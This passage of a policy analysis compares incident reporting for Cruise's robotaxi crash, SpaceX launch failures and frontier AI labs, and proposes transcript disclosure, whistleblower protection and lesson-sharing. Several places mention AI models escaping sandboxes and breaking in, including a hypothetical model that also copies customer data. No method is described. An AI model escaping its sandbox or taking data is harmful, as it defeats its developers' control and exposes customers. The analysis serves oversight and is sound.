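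The penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California. AI developers have no comparable permit for a regulator to suspend, so a similar omission would mostly expose them to fines.

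Quinn Emanuel's report was frank about Cruise's managers, but it described their motives more favourably than Cruise did when it made its admission to prosecutors ten months later. A company-commissioned inquiry can therefore be useful for establishing what happened but unreliable on whether anyone meant to mislead.

### Why an AI omission would be harder to spot

Launch companies would find it difficult to do what Cruise did, because other people can see a rocket explode and more than one agency usually follows the investigation. According to GAO, NTSB staff have observed almost all company-led investigations. In Cruise's case, a second agency exposed the gap in the company's account. The FAA's weak point is getting information early. According to its records on Flight 7, the FAA activated the debris zones four minutes after Starship began to lose contact, and SpaceX confirmed the breakup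 15 minutes after that. SpaceX disputes the Journal's account.

An AI incident is more like the Cruise crash, because the company usually holds the only complete recording. A developer could accurately report, in the short description California requires, that a model had left its sandbox, but omit that it then copied customer data. The omission could also be unintentional, as when Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an entire incident.

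A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring the unedited transcript along with the developer's summary. It could also make the developer correct a report as soon as anyone at the company learns that it is incomplete. Sending the same report to more than one agency would help too, since one might notice what another missed.

Employees are another safeguard. Any of the 100 or more people at Cruise who knew about the dragging could have told a regulator. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report violations or catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a missing section of a transcript might not qualify.

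The FAA also tries to reduce the risks of candour. When staff find a possible rule breach during a mishap investigation, they pass it to inspectors or a separate compliance team and keep the two inquiries apart where possible. An AI regulator could do the same, so that engineers explaining a failure would not be talking to the officials who decide the fine. This separation should not protect a developer that files a false report.

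### Reports the public cannot read

After the Starship explosions of 2025, an FAA spokesperson referred questions about SpaceX's corrective actions to SpaceX, which did not answer them. The FAA usually announces how many corrective actions a company identified, and companies sometimes publish their own summaries, but the full reports rarely become public.

The main reasons for withholding mishap findings are trade secrets and export controls on rocket technology. The FAA told GAO that it would not publish the Aerospace Corporation's outside reviews because they may contain trade secrets and export-controlled information. NASA limits access to its investigations for the same reasons, and also to protect what witnesses told it in confidence. Companies' own reports are likely to raise the same concerns.

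Vogell and Philip obtained a SpaceX report on Flight 7 through a freedom of information request and described it in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (October 2026). SpaceX had used videos taken by airline passengers, cruise guests and visitors to a Club Med resort to count and track pieces of debris, and the report includes maps of where people filmed. But the copy was heavily redacted, and the FAA refused to release information that would show where the debris fell.

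Some secrecy about wreckage is reasonable, because a precise map could lead souvenir hunters or foreign agents to sensitive parts. But a less detailed map would still let outsiders check whether the FAA had closed enough airspace. In studying the danger to marine life, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used SpaceX's data to map where debris from future failures might land. The mapped area was more than three times the size of the area the FAA had closed after Flight 7. Both agencies said the maps were not comparable, since one covered many possible flights and the other a single launch. Data on where the debris actually fell would help show whether the closed area had been large enough.

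AI developers have recently been more open than launch companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published detailed accounts of their own incidents, but they did so voluntarily and chose what to leave out. Anthropic left out three of its four incident transcripts.

### Lessons that stay inside one company

The FAA tried to set up a voluntary system for sharing lessons from launches in 2010, but companies chose not to take part. After the SpaceShipTwo crash, the NTSB recommended a database of lessons from mishaps. The FAA supported the idea and consulted its industry advisory committee about a new attempt in 2023, but the recommendation was still open when GAO reported that December. Launch companies and others gave four reasons for their reluctance, which apply to AI to different degrees:

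| Concern about sharing launch lessons | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| **Competitors could learn trade secrets** | Strongly for training methods, much less for mistakes in setting up a test |
| **Rockets differ too much for lessons to transfer** | Less, since British researchers found behaviour like that of Mythos 5 in other companies' models |
| **Companies could face penalties or bad publicity** | Equally, since there are so few frontier developers that outsiders could often guess which one was involved |
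| **Details could endanger national security** | Strongly for a working method of escaping a sandbox |

Even launch companies share some information. One discovered that an oxidiser, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn, could make titanium plumbing explode. The company tested the problem with NASA and published specifications for the industry. Companies told GAO they were more willing to share information about processes than designs. Human error is also common to every company, regardless of its rocket design.

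The equivalent lessons for AI would be practical, such as how to confirm that a sandbox is sealed, or why an agent needs a proper way to abandon an impossible task. Developers could share these lessons without revealing how they train their models. They already have a channel in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

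Wider disclosure can help other organisations find their own incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to look. A private warning from OpenAI to Anthropic might have prompted the same search, but it might not have reached universities, smaller developers or government testers, who run similar experiments.

### What could stay secret

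Confidentiality can improve an investigation. The US military treats the analysis in its safety investigations as privileged and uses it only to prevent further mishaps, so that people can admit mistakes without supplying evidence against themselves. An engineer at an AI developer may say as little as possible if they expect their interview to appear in a newspaper, and the developer has reason to write a vague report if it expects a rival to read it.

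These arguments justify withholding parts of a report, but seldom all of it. An AI regulator could divide one roughly like this:

| Part of the report | Reason to withhold it | What the regulator could publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Who was affected** | Victims' privacy and security | The number of victims, the kind of harm and whether the developer told them |
| **How the model got out** | Attackers could copy the method | The type of weakness, with details after the affected companies had fixed it |
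| **How the developer trained the model** | Trade secrets | Whether other models might have the same fault |
| **What employees said** | Candour | The organisational causes, without names |
| **Corrective actions** | Some reveal security measures | How many there are, what each is for and which ones someone has checked |

The regulator would have to write the summary, or at least compare it with the full report, because a developer could otherwise leave out the worst part, as Cruise did. Other developers could receive a more detailed version under a duty of confidentiality.

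Aviation has a separate model for near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with funding from the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details before publishing any. NASA's role matters because it can't punish the people who report to it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

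An AI reporting scheme could collect reports of near misses from individual engineers as well as companies. It would need to pool reports or delay publication, since a description of an unusual experiment might identify both the developer and the team. California will soon face this problem with its anonymised summaries, though it exempts the underlying reports from its public records law. If only two or three developers file reports in a year, even a short summary may reveal which company each report came from.
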